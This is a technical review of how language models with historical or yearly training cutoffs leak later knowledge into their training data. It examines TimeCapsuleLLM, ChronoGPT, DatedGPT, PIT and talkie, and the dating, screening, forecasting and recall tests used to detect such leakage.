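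Most library marks reveal little about later history, but a model can learn them very well because the same words recur in thousands of books. This repetition is probably why TimeCapsuleLLM, which was trained on texts from 1800 to 1875, produced the phrase "Digitized by Google". In *TIMECAPSULE*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) report that they cleaned the model's 136,302 documents by converting old characters to modern ones, removing scanning debris such as control characters, tidying the spacing and discarding very short texts. None of these steps targets a notice made of ordinary English words.

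Grigorian and Yaghoobian also report that no year after 1875 appears in their 16 billion words, which they take as confirmation that the text contains no later material. This is weak evidence, since Google's notice and many modern prefaces contain no year. The result is also hard to believe, since in the Polish collection genuine old books mention future years and scanning errors create more of them. A count of exactly zero suggests that an earlier step removed such numbers or that the search missed them.

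## ChronoGPT and DatedGPT: yearly cutoffs built from recent dated text

Web pages in large archives have a machine-recorded date, so developers who use recent text can avoid many of the errors in library catalogues. Economists have used such text to train series of models with a new cutoff each year, so that their forecasting tests avoid lookahead bias. To test how well a model would have traded on the news of 2015, they use one whose training text ends in 2014, and for the news of 2016 they use one whose text ends in 2015.

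Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, found signs of hindsight when models predicted election winners from candidates' biographies. Instructing a model to ignore events after a cutoff can help only if the model can identify which facts came later. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025), in *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, asked models to put familiar facts in order of date, sometimes after selecting those that met a condition. Most failures on the two-step task came from the selection step. GPT-5 made no errors when it could reason at length. However, even a model that can date every fact still has the later ones in its weights, where they can affect its forecasts.

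### Three sets of yearly models

*Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) presents two series of models with cutoffs from 1999 onwards. ChronoGPT predicts the next token, like the other models described so far. ChronoBERT fills in a missing word using the text on both sides of it, which suits it to classifying text rather than writing it. *DatedGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) and *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (Kelly, Schwab and colleagues, 2026) describe later series trained on much more text. Kelly and colleagues call their models PIT, for "point-in-time".

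| Model | Yearly cutoffs | Weights | Training text | Date used for the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChronoBERT | 1999–2024 | 149 million | 7 billion tokens from before 2000, then 65 billion from later years | publication |
| ChronoGPT | 1999–2024 | 1.55 billion | the same text | publication |
| DatedGPT | 2013–2024 | 1.3 billion | about 100 billion tokens for each model | collection |
| PIT-1.5B | 2013–2024 | 1.5 billion | 170 billion tokens by the last cutoff | collection |
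| PIT-4B | 2013–2024 | 4 billion | 1 trillion tokens by the last cutoff | collection |

He and colleagues had only 7 billion tokens of good text from before 2000, drawn from old web pages, archived news and scientific publications. They therefore trained the first ChronoGPT on the same text about ten times. The PIT models are trained on FineWeb, a collection of English web pages that Hugging Face selected from the archive of Common Crawl, a non-profit that has copied web pages since 2007. DatedGPT is trained on FineWeb-Edu, the part of FineWeb with the most educational value. Hugging Face's paper *FineWeb* reports 96 crawls since 2013 and only three earlier ones, in an older format. The FineWeb dataset and the PIT and DatedGPT series all start in 2013.

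Yan and colleagues train every DatedGPT model from scratch on the same number of tokens, while the other two teams continue training the previous year's model on the new year's text. Continued training takes less compute, but if a document written after 2003 slips into the 2003 text, it is also in the training data of every later model. The 2024 model has also had more training than the 2014 model, so a difference between them may not come from their cutoffs.

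Recent judgments about what is worth reading influence which old texts the models learn from. He et al. kept only documents that a classifier had scored above two for educational value. The same classifier selected the pages in FineWeb-Edu, and its makers trained it on ratings from Llama 3, a model released in 2024. This filtering does not add facts from 2024 to a model with a 1999 cutoff.

### The several dates of a web page

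Unlike a printed book, a web page can change at the same address for decades, so it has at least three dates: when it was first published, when it was last revised, and when a crawler saved a copy. For example, one row in Hugging Face's *fineweb edu* contains a leaflet for parents with the note "Updated March 2011". The copy comes from a 2013 crawl, and the note doesn't include the date the leaflet was first published.

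For any saved copy, call these dates $p$ (publication), $r$ (last revision) and $c$ (collection). They always come in the same order:

$$p \le r \le c.$$

A copy that was already in the archive at the cutoff $\tau$, so that $c \le \tau$, cannot contain later revisions. A filter that requires only $p \le \tau$ can let in text that was revised after the cutoff.

Suppose that in March 2015 a business site publishes a profile that begins "Northway is a fast-growing airline". Northway goes bankrupt in January 2018. In February an editor changes the opening to "Northway was an airline" and adds a paragraph about the bankruptcy. The page keeps its address and original publication date. A developer now wants a model with a cutoff at the end of 2016.

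| Saved copy | Published | Last revised | Collected | Filter by publication date | Filter by collection date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline profile, early copy | March 2015 | March 2015 | June 2015 | kept | kept |
| Airline profile, late copy | March 2015 | February 2018 | April 2018 | kept | rejected |
| Cake recipe, only copy | May 1998 | May 1998 | April 2018 | kept | rejected |

If the late copy gets into the training text, the model may label a positive 2017 headline about Northway's new routes as bad news for its shares, and an evaluator would mistake this for foresight. Searching the text for mentions of years after 2016 would find the new paragraph, but it would miss an edit that only changed "is" to "was" or deleted a sentence of praise. The problem is most severe for encyclopedia articles, which volunteers may revise for twenty years after they are created. To include an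 encyclopedia, a developer needs a copy of the whole work saved before the cutoff.

Filtering by collection date is safer, but it wrongly excludes the recipe. The collection date is also a poor guide to when people wrote the text. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that a page collected in 2015 may date from the 1990s. This hardly matters for a forecasting test, which only requires that later text is absent, but it would matter to a historian who took the 2015 model as a record of what people were writing that year.

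According to the *FineWeb Datasheet*, FineWeb's date field contains the date each page was crawled. Kelly and colleagues mistakenly describe these dates as publication timestamps. The mistake doesn't weaken the cutoff, since the crawl date is the stricter of the two.

FineWeb's makers removed duplicates within each crawl but left copies of the same page in different crawls. Those copies are valuable for a yearly series because an early copy shows the page as it was before later edits. When the makers tried keeping only one copy per web address, they lost 71.5% of the tokens.

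He et al. filter training text by publication date. They warn that a wrong date, for example on a scanned paper document, could let later text into their models. A correctly dated web page that was later revised would have the same effect.

### Screening the instruction data

Nearly all the pairs of requests and answers available for instruction tuning date from the 2020s, so He and colleagues, and later Kelly and colleagues, asked an AI model to remove the pairs that contained knowledge from after the cutoff.

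*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* describes how He's team made ChronoGPT-Instruct using a small set of textbook exercises, a set of pairs generated by GPT-3, and a large public mixture called Tulu-3. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then checked each pair for anything unavailable before 2000. The team also instructed it to reject subjects that became important only after 1999 and any pair it was unsure about. They kept a pair only if GPT-4.1 passed it with the maximum confidence of 10. The developer Huanyu Zhang repeated the selection for an independent version of the model and reports in *ChronoGPT-Instruct (replication)* that 425,119 of 647,944 pairs remained, so about a third failed.

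The team used the same set for every model from 1999 to 2024, since anything known before 2000 was also known before each later cutoff. But the team screened pairs by the age of the knowledge in them, while the formal condition in its paper concerns the date of the document. GPT-3 did not exist in 1999, so none of the pairs it wrote meets that condition for the 1999 model. Zhang's claim that this model never saw text created after 1999 therefore cannot be right.

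Screening training pairs for facts from after the cutoff does not change the style or assumptions of the answers that remain. Suppose the question in a pair is how a manager should respond to an employee who cries at work, and the answer recommends listening without judgment and respecting boundaries. The pair could easily pass because it mentions no event or product from after the cutoff, but it would teach a 1999 model the tone and some of the workplace values of the 2020s. This may be harmless if the model is used to sort headlines, but it would be a serious fault in a study of attitudes.

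The team suspects that the fixed set has blurred the differences between its models by training them all on the language of "a single, static historical era". This seems reasonable, but the era may not be the 1990s, because the pairs express knowledge from before 2000 in the language of people and models from the 2020s.

Kelly and colleagues instead asked a smaller model, gpt-5-nano, whether a text states facts that "could become outdated". Their prompt does not mention a cutoff. Its examples of text to accept include "React 18 introduced concurrent rendering", a statement about a programming tool released in 2022, and a tutorial using Amazon's Lambda service, which did not exist until late 2014. Both contain knowledge that is too recent for a model with a 2013 cutoff.

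The prompt does not distinguish facts that stay true from facts that were known before the cutoff. It will always be true that the Berlin Wall fell in 1989, but a model with a cutoff of 1980 should not know it. The team's filters kept about 94% of one large set of programming examples, so the early models could well have been trained on examples involving later software. Most of the tuning data consists of programming, mathematics and formatting exercises, which limits the damage. Still, training a 2013 model on tutorials for later products gives it some indication of which technologies succeeded, and this could help it judge technology shares.

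Yan and colleagues used no existing instruction data because later knowledge in it is hard to detect. Instead, they had a 2026 model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, write about 60,000 question-and-answer pairs for each year from that year's web pages. Each pair could use only words from its source page and a list of function words such as pronouns and conjunctions, and a program discarded pairs that broke this rule. The rule keeps out the names of later products and people. But a pair can still contain information that its source doesn't, although the team says the rule strictly guarantees otherwise. For example, a 2015 page about Donald Trump's campaign for president probably contains most of the words needed to say that he won.

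### What the teams' checks found

To check ChronoGPT's cutoffs, He and colleagues asked each model to name American presidents and complete sentences about major events. The prompt for presidents listed three presidents with the years they took office, then gave a fourth year and left the name for the model to fill in. The events were the Enron scandal, the SARS outbreak, the subprime crisis, the Brexit vote, the Covid pandemic and the release of ChatGPT.

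| Model | Presidents before the cutoff | Presidents after the cutoff | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChronoBERT | 68 of 78 correct | 1 of 78 | 72 of 80 | 0 of 76 |
| ChronoGPT | 77 of 78 | 4 of 78 | 74 of 80 | 0 of 76 |
| ChronoGPT-Instruct | 67 of 83 | none | 76 of 80 | 0 of 76 |

All five correct answers after the cutoff name Trump as the president who took office in 2025. They come from models with cutoffs between 2017 and 2020, when Trump was already president. The same models also named him for 2021, when Joe Biden took office, so they were probably repeating a name common in their training text. The 1999 version of ChronoGPT answered "Obama" for 2017, although its training text ended nine years before Barack Obama became president. The name was in the prompt, which listed him as the previous president.

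These results make a large leak unlikely, but they are weak evidence against small ones. The team asked 26 closely related versions of each model only a dozen questions, all about very famous facts. The check also counts only the most probable answer. A few late documents might raise the probability of the right answer from one in a million to one in ten, and the model would still not give it. Such shifts could add up in a forecasting test with thousands of headlines. Zhang has written code to repeat the checks on the independent version but has not reported results.

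Yan and colleagues measured each DatedGPT base model's perplexity on headlines about listed companies from every quarter between 2013 and 2024. Perplexity is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability. For the 2020 model, it turned upward around the cutoff and then rose steadily, and the other models showed the same pattern at their own cutoffs. The method comes from *Dated Data*, the study of stated and effective cutoffs.

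This check uses far more text than the questions about presidents, and it would reveal a model trained on a whole extra year of news. But it averages over many headlines, so a few thousand pages from after the cutoff among 100 billion tokens would barely change the curve.

Kelly and colleagues report no direct test for leakage. They say their models are free of it "by construction", which fairly describes base training on pages with reliable collection dates but does not cover the instruction data. *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2025) proposes a check that could help, because it examines the forecasts themselves. If a model is more accurate on prompts that probably resemble its training text, some of its accuracy comes from memory.

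### Do these models set a lower bound?

*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* presents the forecasts of ChronoGPT-Instruct as a conservative lower bound on what a model can predict without hindsight. In the supporting experiment, models classified company headlines from January 2007 to July 2023 by whether they were favourable for the share price. A simulated portfolio bought shares with favourable news and bet against those with unfavourable news. The team compared Sharpe ratios, which divide a portfolio's average return by how much the return fluctuates.

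ChronoGPT-Instruct, always with a cutoff before the year of the headline, reached 0.95. Two models that could have read about many of the outcomes did better: Qwen-1.5-1.8B-Chat reached 1.53 and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct 1.76. Both are larger and learned from far more text, so they should also be better at understanding headlines. If they are, ChronoGPT-Instruct understates what they could do without hindsight, and dividing its score by theirs gives a minimum for the honest share:

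$$\frac{0.95}{1.76} \approx 54\%, \qquad \frac{0.95}{1.53} \approx 62\%.$$

Part of this argument is sound. If a model's training text is clean, its result is a lower bound on how much was predictable from the text of the time, even if the model is weak. But the percentages also assume that a more capable model always earns more when neither model has hindsight. The experiment gives a reason to doubt this, because Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which could also have read about many outcomes, reached only 0.38. The same division would imply that 250% of its performance was free of hindsight.

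The percentages also depend heavily on the clean model and the test. Yan and colleagues ran a similar experiment on 61,290 headlines from 2014 to 2024. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct reached 3.75, ChronoGPT-Instruct 0.59 and the instruction-tuned DatedGPT 3.20. The share of Llama's result not due to leakage would be at least 16% with ChronoGPT-Instruct as the clean model and at least 85% with DatedGPT. Both bounds can be correct, since a lower bound may be far below the true share, but a bound of 16% is not very informative.

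Comparing models of the same design measures hindsight better. Yan and colleagues scored each year's headlines with the previous year's version of a model, then scored all the headlines again with the 2024 version.

| Model | Sharpe ratio, previous year's version | Sharpe ratio, 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| PIT-4B, base | 3.37 | 3.52 |
| PIT-4B, instruction-tuned | 0.86 | 1.46 |
| DatedGPT, base | 0.78 | 1.27 |
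| DatedGPT, instruction-tuned | 3.20 | 3.65 |
| ChronoGPT, base | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| ChronoGPT, instruction-tuned | 0.59 | 1.22 |

The 2024 version did better in five of the six cases. This is reasonable evidence of hindsight, especially for DatedGPT, whose versions all had the same amount of base training. However, the later versions also understand language slightly better. On general tests, the instruction-tuned DatedGPT averages 39.4 for the 2013 version and 41.8 for the 2024 version.

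Yan and colleagues also tested whether the 2024 version's verdict $s^b$ adds anything to the earlier version's verdict $s^f$. Leaving out the terms that account for differences between companies and days, they fitted next-day returns $r$ with

$$r = \beta_1 s^f + \beta_2 (s^b - s^f).$$

They interpret a positive $\beta_2$ as a premium from hindsight. For the instruction-tuned DatedGPT it was worth 0.264% of return for each standard deviation of the difference, far more than chance would explain. But the equation can also be written as

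$$r = (\beta_1 - \beta_2)\, s^f + \beta_2 s^b,$$

so $\beta_2$ is just the weight on the second verdict once the first is known. Two human analysts who read the same headline without knowing the outcome would make different mistakes, and the second opinion would usually add something too. To isolate hindsight, the team would need to run the same test on two versions that both have cutoffs before the headline. They do not report such a comparison.

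Experiments show less lookahead bias when they don't ask the model for a verdict. He et al. fitted a separate statistical model to predict returns from the numbers a language model computes internally while reading a headline. The Sharpe ratio was 4.80 with ChronoBERT, 4.92 with ChronoGPT, and 4.90 with an 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 that has a December 2023 cutoff. They concluded that lookahead bias was modest in this application. The version with a cutoff just before each headline also beat most of the other versions, including later ones. They suggest that a model works best on the language of its own time, since a phrase such as "supply-chain disruptions" can acquire new associations.

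Kelly and colleagues used a similar method on news from 2014 to May 2020. Trading on predictions from their instruction-tuned PIT-4B, with a cutoff before each year's news, earned between 11% and 12.5% a year beyond what the returns of the two final versions could explain. They suggest that later text may change a model's internal representations without making them more useful for predicting returns. If so, a model without leakage can outperform a more capable one that has read the outcomes, and the ratio of their scores is no longer a lower bound on the share of the more capable model's performance that doesn't come from leakage.

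## History-Event: testing for knowledge of events after the cutoff

A forecasting score doesn't separate hindsight from skill, so some developers test their models more directly for knowledge of events after the cutoff. Luo and colleagues built the History-Event benchmark to test TypewriterLM and other historical models this way. It contains 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025, taken from Wikipedia's century timelines. They measured how improbable a description of an event was under each model, and then asked the models about the event.

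### How surprising a model finds a text

Surprisingness is a measure of how improbable a model finds a text. If the text is *B* bytes long and the model gave its tokens the probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, then

$$\text{surprisingness} = \frac{-\sum_i \ln p_i}{B \ln 2}.$$

The result is in bits per byte. Each halving of a token's probability adds one bit to the total.

The phrase "Peace in 1918" has 13 bytes, one for each letter, digit and space. A model that has read about the end of the war might give "Peace" a probability of 1/64, "in" 1/4 and "1918" 1/32. These probabilities correspond to 6, 2 and 5 bits, so the total is 13 bits and the surprisingness is 1.0. A model with a 1913 cutoff might give the year a probability of only 1/32,768, or 15 bits, which raises the total to 23 bits and the surprisingness to 1.77.

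Dividing by bytes allows comparisons between models that tokenize text differently. For example, the Polish models of *Wieszcz-XIX* need almost twice as many tokens as a modern Polish model for a set of post-1918 terms.

Levine and colleagues tried this measure on talkie before History-Event existed. They scored nearly 5,000 short event descriptions from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day" and averaged the scores by decade. Surprisingness rose after the 1930 cutoff, most clearly for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. They presented this as an early look at how well talkie anticipates the future, not as a test for leaks.

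The delay in the rise has at least two possible explanations. Events of the 1930s involve many of the same people and institutions as the newspapers of the 1920s, so they might not be very surprising even to a model with no leakage. Leaked text about Roosevelt and the Second World War would also lower the scores for the 1930s and 1940s. The chart shows only talkie, so we can't use it to distinguish between these explanations or to compare talkie with a modern model on the same descriptions.

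Luo and colleagues also ran their test on a modern model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its scores stayed roughly flat across the decades and fell slightly for recent ones, while the historical models' scores began to rise around their cutoffs. Later events are therefore not harder for every model to predict, and the rise is related to the historical models' training data.

The table gives average surprisingness before and after each model's cutoff. GPT-1900 (3.29 billion weights) and Mr. Chatterbox (340 million) are smaller historical models. TypewriterLM has two instruction-tuned versions, one trained on 1,030 examples (LIMA) and one on 287,860 (Self-Instruct).

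| Model | Cutoff | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, base | 1930 | 1.138 | 1.605 | 1.41 |
| Talkie, chat | 1930 | 1.320 | 1.870 | 1.42 |
| TypewriterLM, base | 1913 | 1.235 | 1.604 | 1.30 |
| TypewriterLM, Self-Instruct | 1913 | 1.227 | 1.616 | 1.32 |
| TypewriterLM, LIMA | 1913 | 1.958 | 2.540 | 1.30 |
| GPT-1900, base | 1900 | 1.455 | 2.038 | 1.40 |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 1.671 | 2.254 | 1.35 |
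| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.650 | 1.960 | 1.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2023 | 0.855 | 1.214 | 1.42 |

Llama's ratio is much less certain than the others because it rests on only 38 events after the cutoff. The ratios also rank the models poorly by how much leakage they have. Talkie has one of the highest ratios despite known leaks. TimeCapsuleLLM has the lowest, though it shows no sign of knowledge of any event after 1875 in the recall test below. Its ratio is low partly because it also assigns low probability to the earlier events.

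### Why a rise does not prove that the training text is clean

As with DatedGPT's perplexity curves, averaging hides a small leak. Suppose a clean version of talkie's base model would score 1.605 on events after its cutoff. If one in twenty of those events leaked so thoroughly that it was no more surprising to the model than an earlier event, the average would fall to 1.582 and the ratio from 1.41 to 1.39. A reader who saw only the ratio of 1.39 would have no reason to suspect that dozens of events had leaked.

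New vocabulary can also cause a rise, which is then weak evidence about knowledge of events. For *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur put 14 post-1918 terms and 14 period terms into sentences written in the same old-fashioned style. The largest model's surprisal was about 3.1 bits per byte higher on the later terms, while two modern Polish models showed no such gap. The result was almost the same with 14 other later terms that Kocur had never used to filter the training text, including the Polish words for penicillin, radar and helicopter. This is good evidence that the model lacks most later vocabulary. But the gap appeared even though the training text contains the Proust translations and other late works described earlier.

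The model's surprisal was 8.17 bits per byte for "NKWD", the Polish abbreviation for Stalin's secret police, but only 0.73 for the Polish for "second world war". That phrase scored low because each of its words was ordinary in 1900, so the score doesn't show that the model has read about the war.

The surprisingness tests for talkie and TypewriterLM draw on earlier work by Duderstadt and Helm (2026), which ran into a related problem. *A Model of the Language Process* describes a model that predicts both the missing words in a document and its year of publication, trained on American English from 1990 to 2019. When they gave it a year and the sentence "President ___ made a speech today", its most probable name was Obama for every year. The names matched the right years only after they removed each name's general probability and looked at how strongly it pointed to a particular year. A raw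 probability depends on both how common something is in the training text and how closely it is tied to a date, and so does surprisingness.

Liu tested the measure more rigorously on Lüshi-1840, the Chinese model, by adding later text on purpose. The test material came from *Qingshi gao*, a history compiled between 1914 and 1927 that narrates the years from 1645 to 1911 in order. Since one work covers both sides of the cutoff, its style changes less than that of a mixed collection. Liu also divided each score by that of a modern model, Qwen2.5-7B, to cancel out differences in how hard the passages are. For a set of passages *S*, with $h$ as surprisal per character (the same idea as surprisingness, but counted by characters), the relative score is

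$$r(S) = \frac{h_{\text{Lüshi}}(S)}{h_{\text{Qwen}}(S)}.$$

This relative score was 1.38 times as high for events after 1840 as for events up to 1820. For four other modern models, the ratio was between 0.99 and 1.01.

Liu then trained two smaller models on different text. One used text up to 1840, like the original, and the other used the same text plus 34.3 million characters of later material, mostly court records of the reigns from 1821 onwards. This addition increased the total by 2.7% and reduced the rise in surprise from 1.33 to 1.16. The added share was about fifty times that of the four whole post-1840 books that Liu knows to be in the main collection. A model trained on far more late text than any developer would tolerate can therefore still show higher surprise for later events. An older model by another developer had a ratio of 1.09 even though its training text included *Qingshi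 gao*.

The experiment also shows that the measure depends on which sources are in a model's training text. Lüshi-1840's relative score was already rising in the 1820s, well before the nominal cutoff. The court chronicles in its training text end in 1820, because officials didn't compile those of the next reign until 1856. When Liu added the later records, the new model's scores separated from the 1840 model's in the 1820s, after hardly differing in any earlier decade. The curve is therefore a fair guide to which years the training text covers well, but not to the date of the last document.

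### Asking what the models know

Since surprisingness can't rule out leakage, Luo and colleagues also tested recall. They gave each model a description of an event and asked it to explain what the event was and what year it happened. If a model with a 1913 cutoff can do this for an event from 1950, information from after the cutoff has leaked.

They first removed 196 events whose descriptions contained a year, which left 2,148. Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite answered questions about the remaining events, and they kept the 1,744 events for which it gave the year listed on Wikipedia and showed knowledge of the event. The same model judged the historical models' answers, using its own earlier answers as a reference.

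Under the strict criterion, an answer must give the correct year and some correct information that the question did not contain. The relaxed criterion does not require the year. Under both, an answer that only paraphrases the description scores zero. Luo and colleagues treat the two results as lower and upper bounds on recall.

| Model | Before cutoff, strict | Before cutoff, relaxed | After cutoff, strict | After cutoff, relaxed |
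|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, base | 2.9% | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Talkie, chat | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, base | 0.9% | 6.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| TypewriterLM, Self-Instruct | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| TypewriterLM, LIMA | 3.6% | 20.5% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| GPT-1900, chat | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

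The only strict success after a cutoff is an event that TypewriterLM's Self-Instruct version recalled. It may well be the founding of the International Labour Organization in 1919, which that version dated correctly.

Talkie's chat version has by far the best recall of earlier events, and it passed the strict test on none of the 1,025 events after 1930. Yet its makers know that it has information about Roosevelt's presidency, the Second World War and the United Nations. The strict test can miss such leaks in several ways. For example, Talkie's answer about Roosevelt dated the Agricultural Adjustment Act to 1935 instead of 1933. The strict criterion would reject an answer with that error, even though the model could only have learned of the law from text written after 1930.

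Answers also vary between runs. The table reports no strict success for talkie after 1930, but Luo and colleagues print a reply from a previous run in which talkie's chat version correctly dated the start of the New Deal to 1933. A single run with no successes therefore doesn't show that a model will never produce one.

The team kept only events that Gemini knew, which biased the test towards events that are well known today. The test may therefore miss a leaked yearbook of mineral statistics, which could teach a model about obscure things that no timeline mentions. It also can't detect text written after the cutoff about events before it. If a model describes the Battle of Waterloo using a history written in 1955, the judge counts the answer as correct knowledge from before the cutoff. History-Event doesn't cover attitudes, which need a different kind of question.

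### How much leakage zero correct answers can rule out

A model that recalls almost nothing will pass this test however much post-cutoff text it has read. Luo and colleagues therefore say that post-cutoff recall can measure leakage only if the model can recall earlier events. They don't calculate how much poor recall affects the results, but their published figures are enough for a rough estimate.

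Suppose that a share *q* of the events after the cutoff has leaked into the training text, and that the model recalls a leaked event with probability *r*. If the questions are independent, the chance that it answers none of *n* questions correctly is

$$(1 - qr)^n \approx e^{-nqr}.$$

This chance drops to 5% when *nqr* is about 3. After zero correct answers, the 95% upper limit on the share of leaked events is therefore

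$$q_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{nr}.$$

Medical researchers use the same rule, without the *r*, when a drug trial finds no cases of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that finding no cases doesn't show a drug to be harmless, and that reviewers should ask how thorough the detection methods were. The *r* in the formula above represents this thoroughness.

We can't observe *r* directly, so the estimate assumes that a model recalls leaked events as often as events from before its cutoff. For talkie's chat version and TypewriterLM's base model, the limits are

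$$\frac{3}{1025 \times 0.345} \approx 0.85\%, \qquad \frac{3}{1168 \times 0.009} \approx 29\%.$$

On this assumption, at most about nine of the 1,025 later events have leaked into talkie. The upper limit for TypewriterLM's base model is more than 300 of 1,168, although both models score zero. The table gives the upper limits for every model with no strict success after its cutoff.

| Model | Strict recall before cutoff | Questions about later events | Upper limit on leaked events |
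|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, chat | 34.5% | 1,025 | 0.85% |
| GPT-1900, chat | 5.6% | 1,246 | 4.3% |
| TypewriterLM, LIMA | 3.6% | 1,168 | 7.1% |
| Talkie, base | 2.9% | 1,025 | 10% |
| TypewriterLM, base | 0.9% | 1,168 | 29% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 0.2% | 1,252 | no limit |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 0.0% | 1,350 | no limit |

We cannot set a limit for the last two models from their zero correct answers. TimeCapsuleLLM recalled no earlier events under the strict criterion, so we would expect it to score zero even if its training text covered every later event. With the same coverage, Mr. Chatterbox would score zero about 8% of the time, which is above the 5% threshold used for the limit.

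The figure for TypewriterLM's base model is very uncertain, because its recall of 0.9% comes from only five correct answers to 576 questions about earlier events. With so few correct answers, the true recall could easily be a third as high or twice as high, so the limit could be anywhere between about 13% and 90%.

For all the models, *r* is probably lower than assumed. Thousands of documents in talkie's training text may mention the Battle of Waterloo, while a leaked event may appear in only one or two. If talkie recalled leaked events a tenth as often as earlier ones, its limit would rise from 0.85% to 8.5%. The questions also aren't independent, because a single late yearbook can leak a dozen events from the same year. Nor does the formula account for errors in the judge's marks.

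The relaxed scores give a reason to doubt that talkie knows leaked events in the same way as earlier ones. Its chat version had nine relaxed successes on events after 1930. Before the cutoff, about 65% of its relaxed successes also passed the strict test, so we would expect about six of the nine to pass it too, but none did. Leaked knowledge may be vaguer, with the model picking up some details of an event but not its date. That would fit talkie's muddled dates for the New Deal laws. Several of the nine may instead be lucky guesses or mistakes by the judge.

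Errors by an AI judge matter when scores are this low. *TEMPO* (2026) tests a different AI leak detector on questions whose answers appeared only after the tested models' cutoffs. Any leak the detector reported had to be a false alarm, and the false alarm rate ranged from 0.0% to 0.7%. That detector had a different task and different instructions, so these rates don't carry over to History-Event. But the relaxed scores after the cutoff fall in nearly the same range, 0.0% to 0.9%, so it is unsafe to treat every relaxed success as a leak. There are only nine such successes for talkie and seven for TypewriterLM's Self-Instruct version, so a historian could check them by hand in an afternoon.

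### Why talkie's chat version recalls more

Talkie's strict recall of earlier events rises from 2.9% in the base model to 34.5% in the chat version. Post-training may have helped the model retrieve facts from pretraining, or it may have added new ones.

When a base model continues a question about the Crimean War with more questions, the judge marks the answer wrong even if the model's training data includes a great deal about the war. Instruction tuning trains the model to respond with an explanation and a year.

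The results for TypewriterLM's LIMA version support this explanation. Its 1,030 tuning examples can't contain much information about 576 historical events, yet relaxed recall rose from 6.1% to 20.5%. The much larger Self-Instruct set produced almost the same relaxed score. Learning to answer questions can evidently triple a model's measured recall without adding much knowledge.

Talkie's increase is larger, about sixfold on the relaxed criterion and twelvefold on the strict one, and its post-training offered more opportunities to learn facts. Levine and colleagues tuned the model on question-and-answer pairs from old encyclopedias and other reference works, then trained it towards answers that a Claude model preferred, and finally trained it on conversations between talkie and another Claude model. The encyclopedias may repeat what was already in the base training text, but in a form much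 closer to the test questions. A modern judge may also favour answers with correct dates, and a modern conversation partner's turns may contain facts.

Better retrieval is probably the main cause, but the published results aren't enough to confirm it. An experiment could give the base model several questions with answers before each test question, so that it could pick up the format without further training. If its recall then came close to 34.5%, the base model must already have had the knowledge. The developers could also check whether the newly recalled events appear in the tuning data.

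The answer affects how to interpret the 0.85% limit. If post-training mainly improved retrieval, it should also have made leaked facts in the base model easier to find, so the chat version is the better one to test, even for researchers who plan to use the base model. If post-training mainly taught talkie about earlier events, the 34.5% recall overstates how well the model retrieves facts from its base training. The true limit on leaks in that training would then be higher, perhaps closer to the base model's 10%.

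### Events that nobody could have predicted

Testing on events after the cutoff works best if a correct answer is impossible without later information. Sarkar and Vafa made this idea precise for forecasts. They split an outcome *Y* into the part that was predictable from the information *X* available at the time and an unpredictable remainder:

$$Y = \mu(X) + \varepsilon.$$

A forecast made without hindsight can't be correlated with $\varepsilon$, so any such correlation reveals lookahead bias. But it is hard to find outcomes that are almost entirely $\varepsilon$.

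One example uses the name "COVID-19", which did not exist in autumn 2019. Llama 2, a Meta model with later training data, was given the openings of 1,000 company earnings calls from September to November 2019 and asked for each firm's risks in 2020. When the prompt told the model to consider only information up to the date of the call, "COVID-19" appeared in 6.8% of the answers. Without that instruction, the share was 12.2%.

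Many other answers may have used hindsight without naming the disease. "Pandemic" or "disease outbreak" appeared in 8.0% of the answers about 2020, compared with 2.2% of the answers about 2019, which were based on calls from 2018. Adding "supply chain" to the search raised the shares to 26.6% and 19.7%. These comparisons are weaker evidence of leakage than the disease's name, because a careful analyst could have worried about supply chains in 2019. They still suggest that searching for words nobody could have known at the time finds only part of the leakage.

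Sarkar and Vafa's other example uses close elections. They gave the model short biographies of the two leading candidates in 732 races for the US House of Representatives between 2014 and 2022. Even when the winner's margin was between 0.5% and 2%, the model picked the winner 70% to 80% of the time. Social scientists usually treat such results as close to a coin toss, so this is strong evidence of hindsight. However, some of the hindsight may have come from the prompt, if the online biographies had changed since the election.

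A positive result on these tests shows leakage, as long as the event was unpredictable, but a negative result doesn't rule it out. The same is true of the strict part of History-Event. Nobody in 1913 could have known that a labour organization would begin its work in Washington in 1919, so even one answer that mentions this is convincing evidence of leakage.

Sarkar and Vafa also explain why comparing accuracy before and after a cutoff is a less direct test. Accuracy may fall because the later period was harder to predict. If the later period was easier, accuracy may stay level even though the model had hindsight about the earlier one.

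Chance is the wrong baseline when outcomes are partly predictable. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar and colleagues gave models only the date of a quarter between 2000 and 2024 and asked whether American economic growth had been above or below 2%. They scored the answers by how often a model rated a strong quarter above a weak one, so random guessing gives 0.5. A version of ChronoGPT with a 2011 cutoff scored 0.64 overall and 0.60 on quarters from 2012 onwards, which it could not have read about. It apparently had general associations with dates and eras that happened to match the actual growth.

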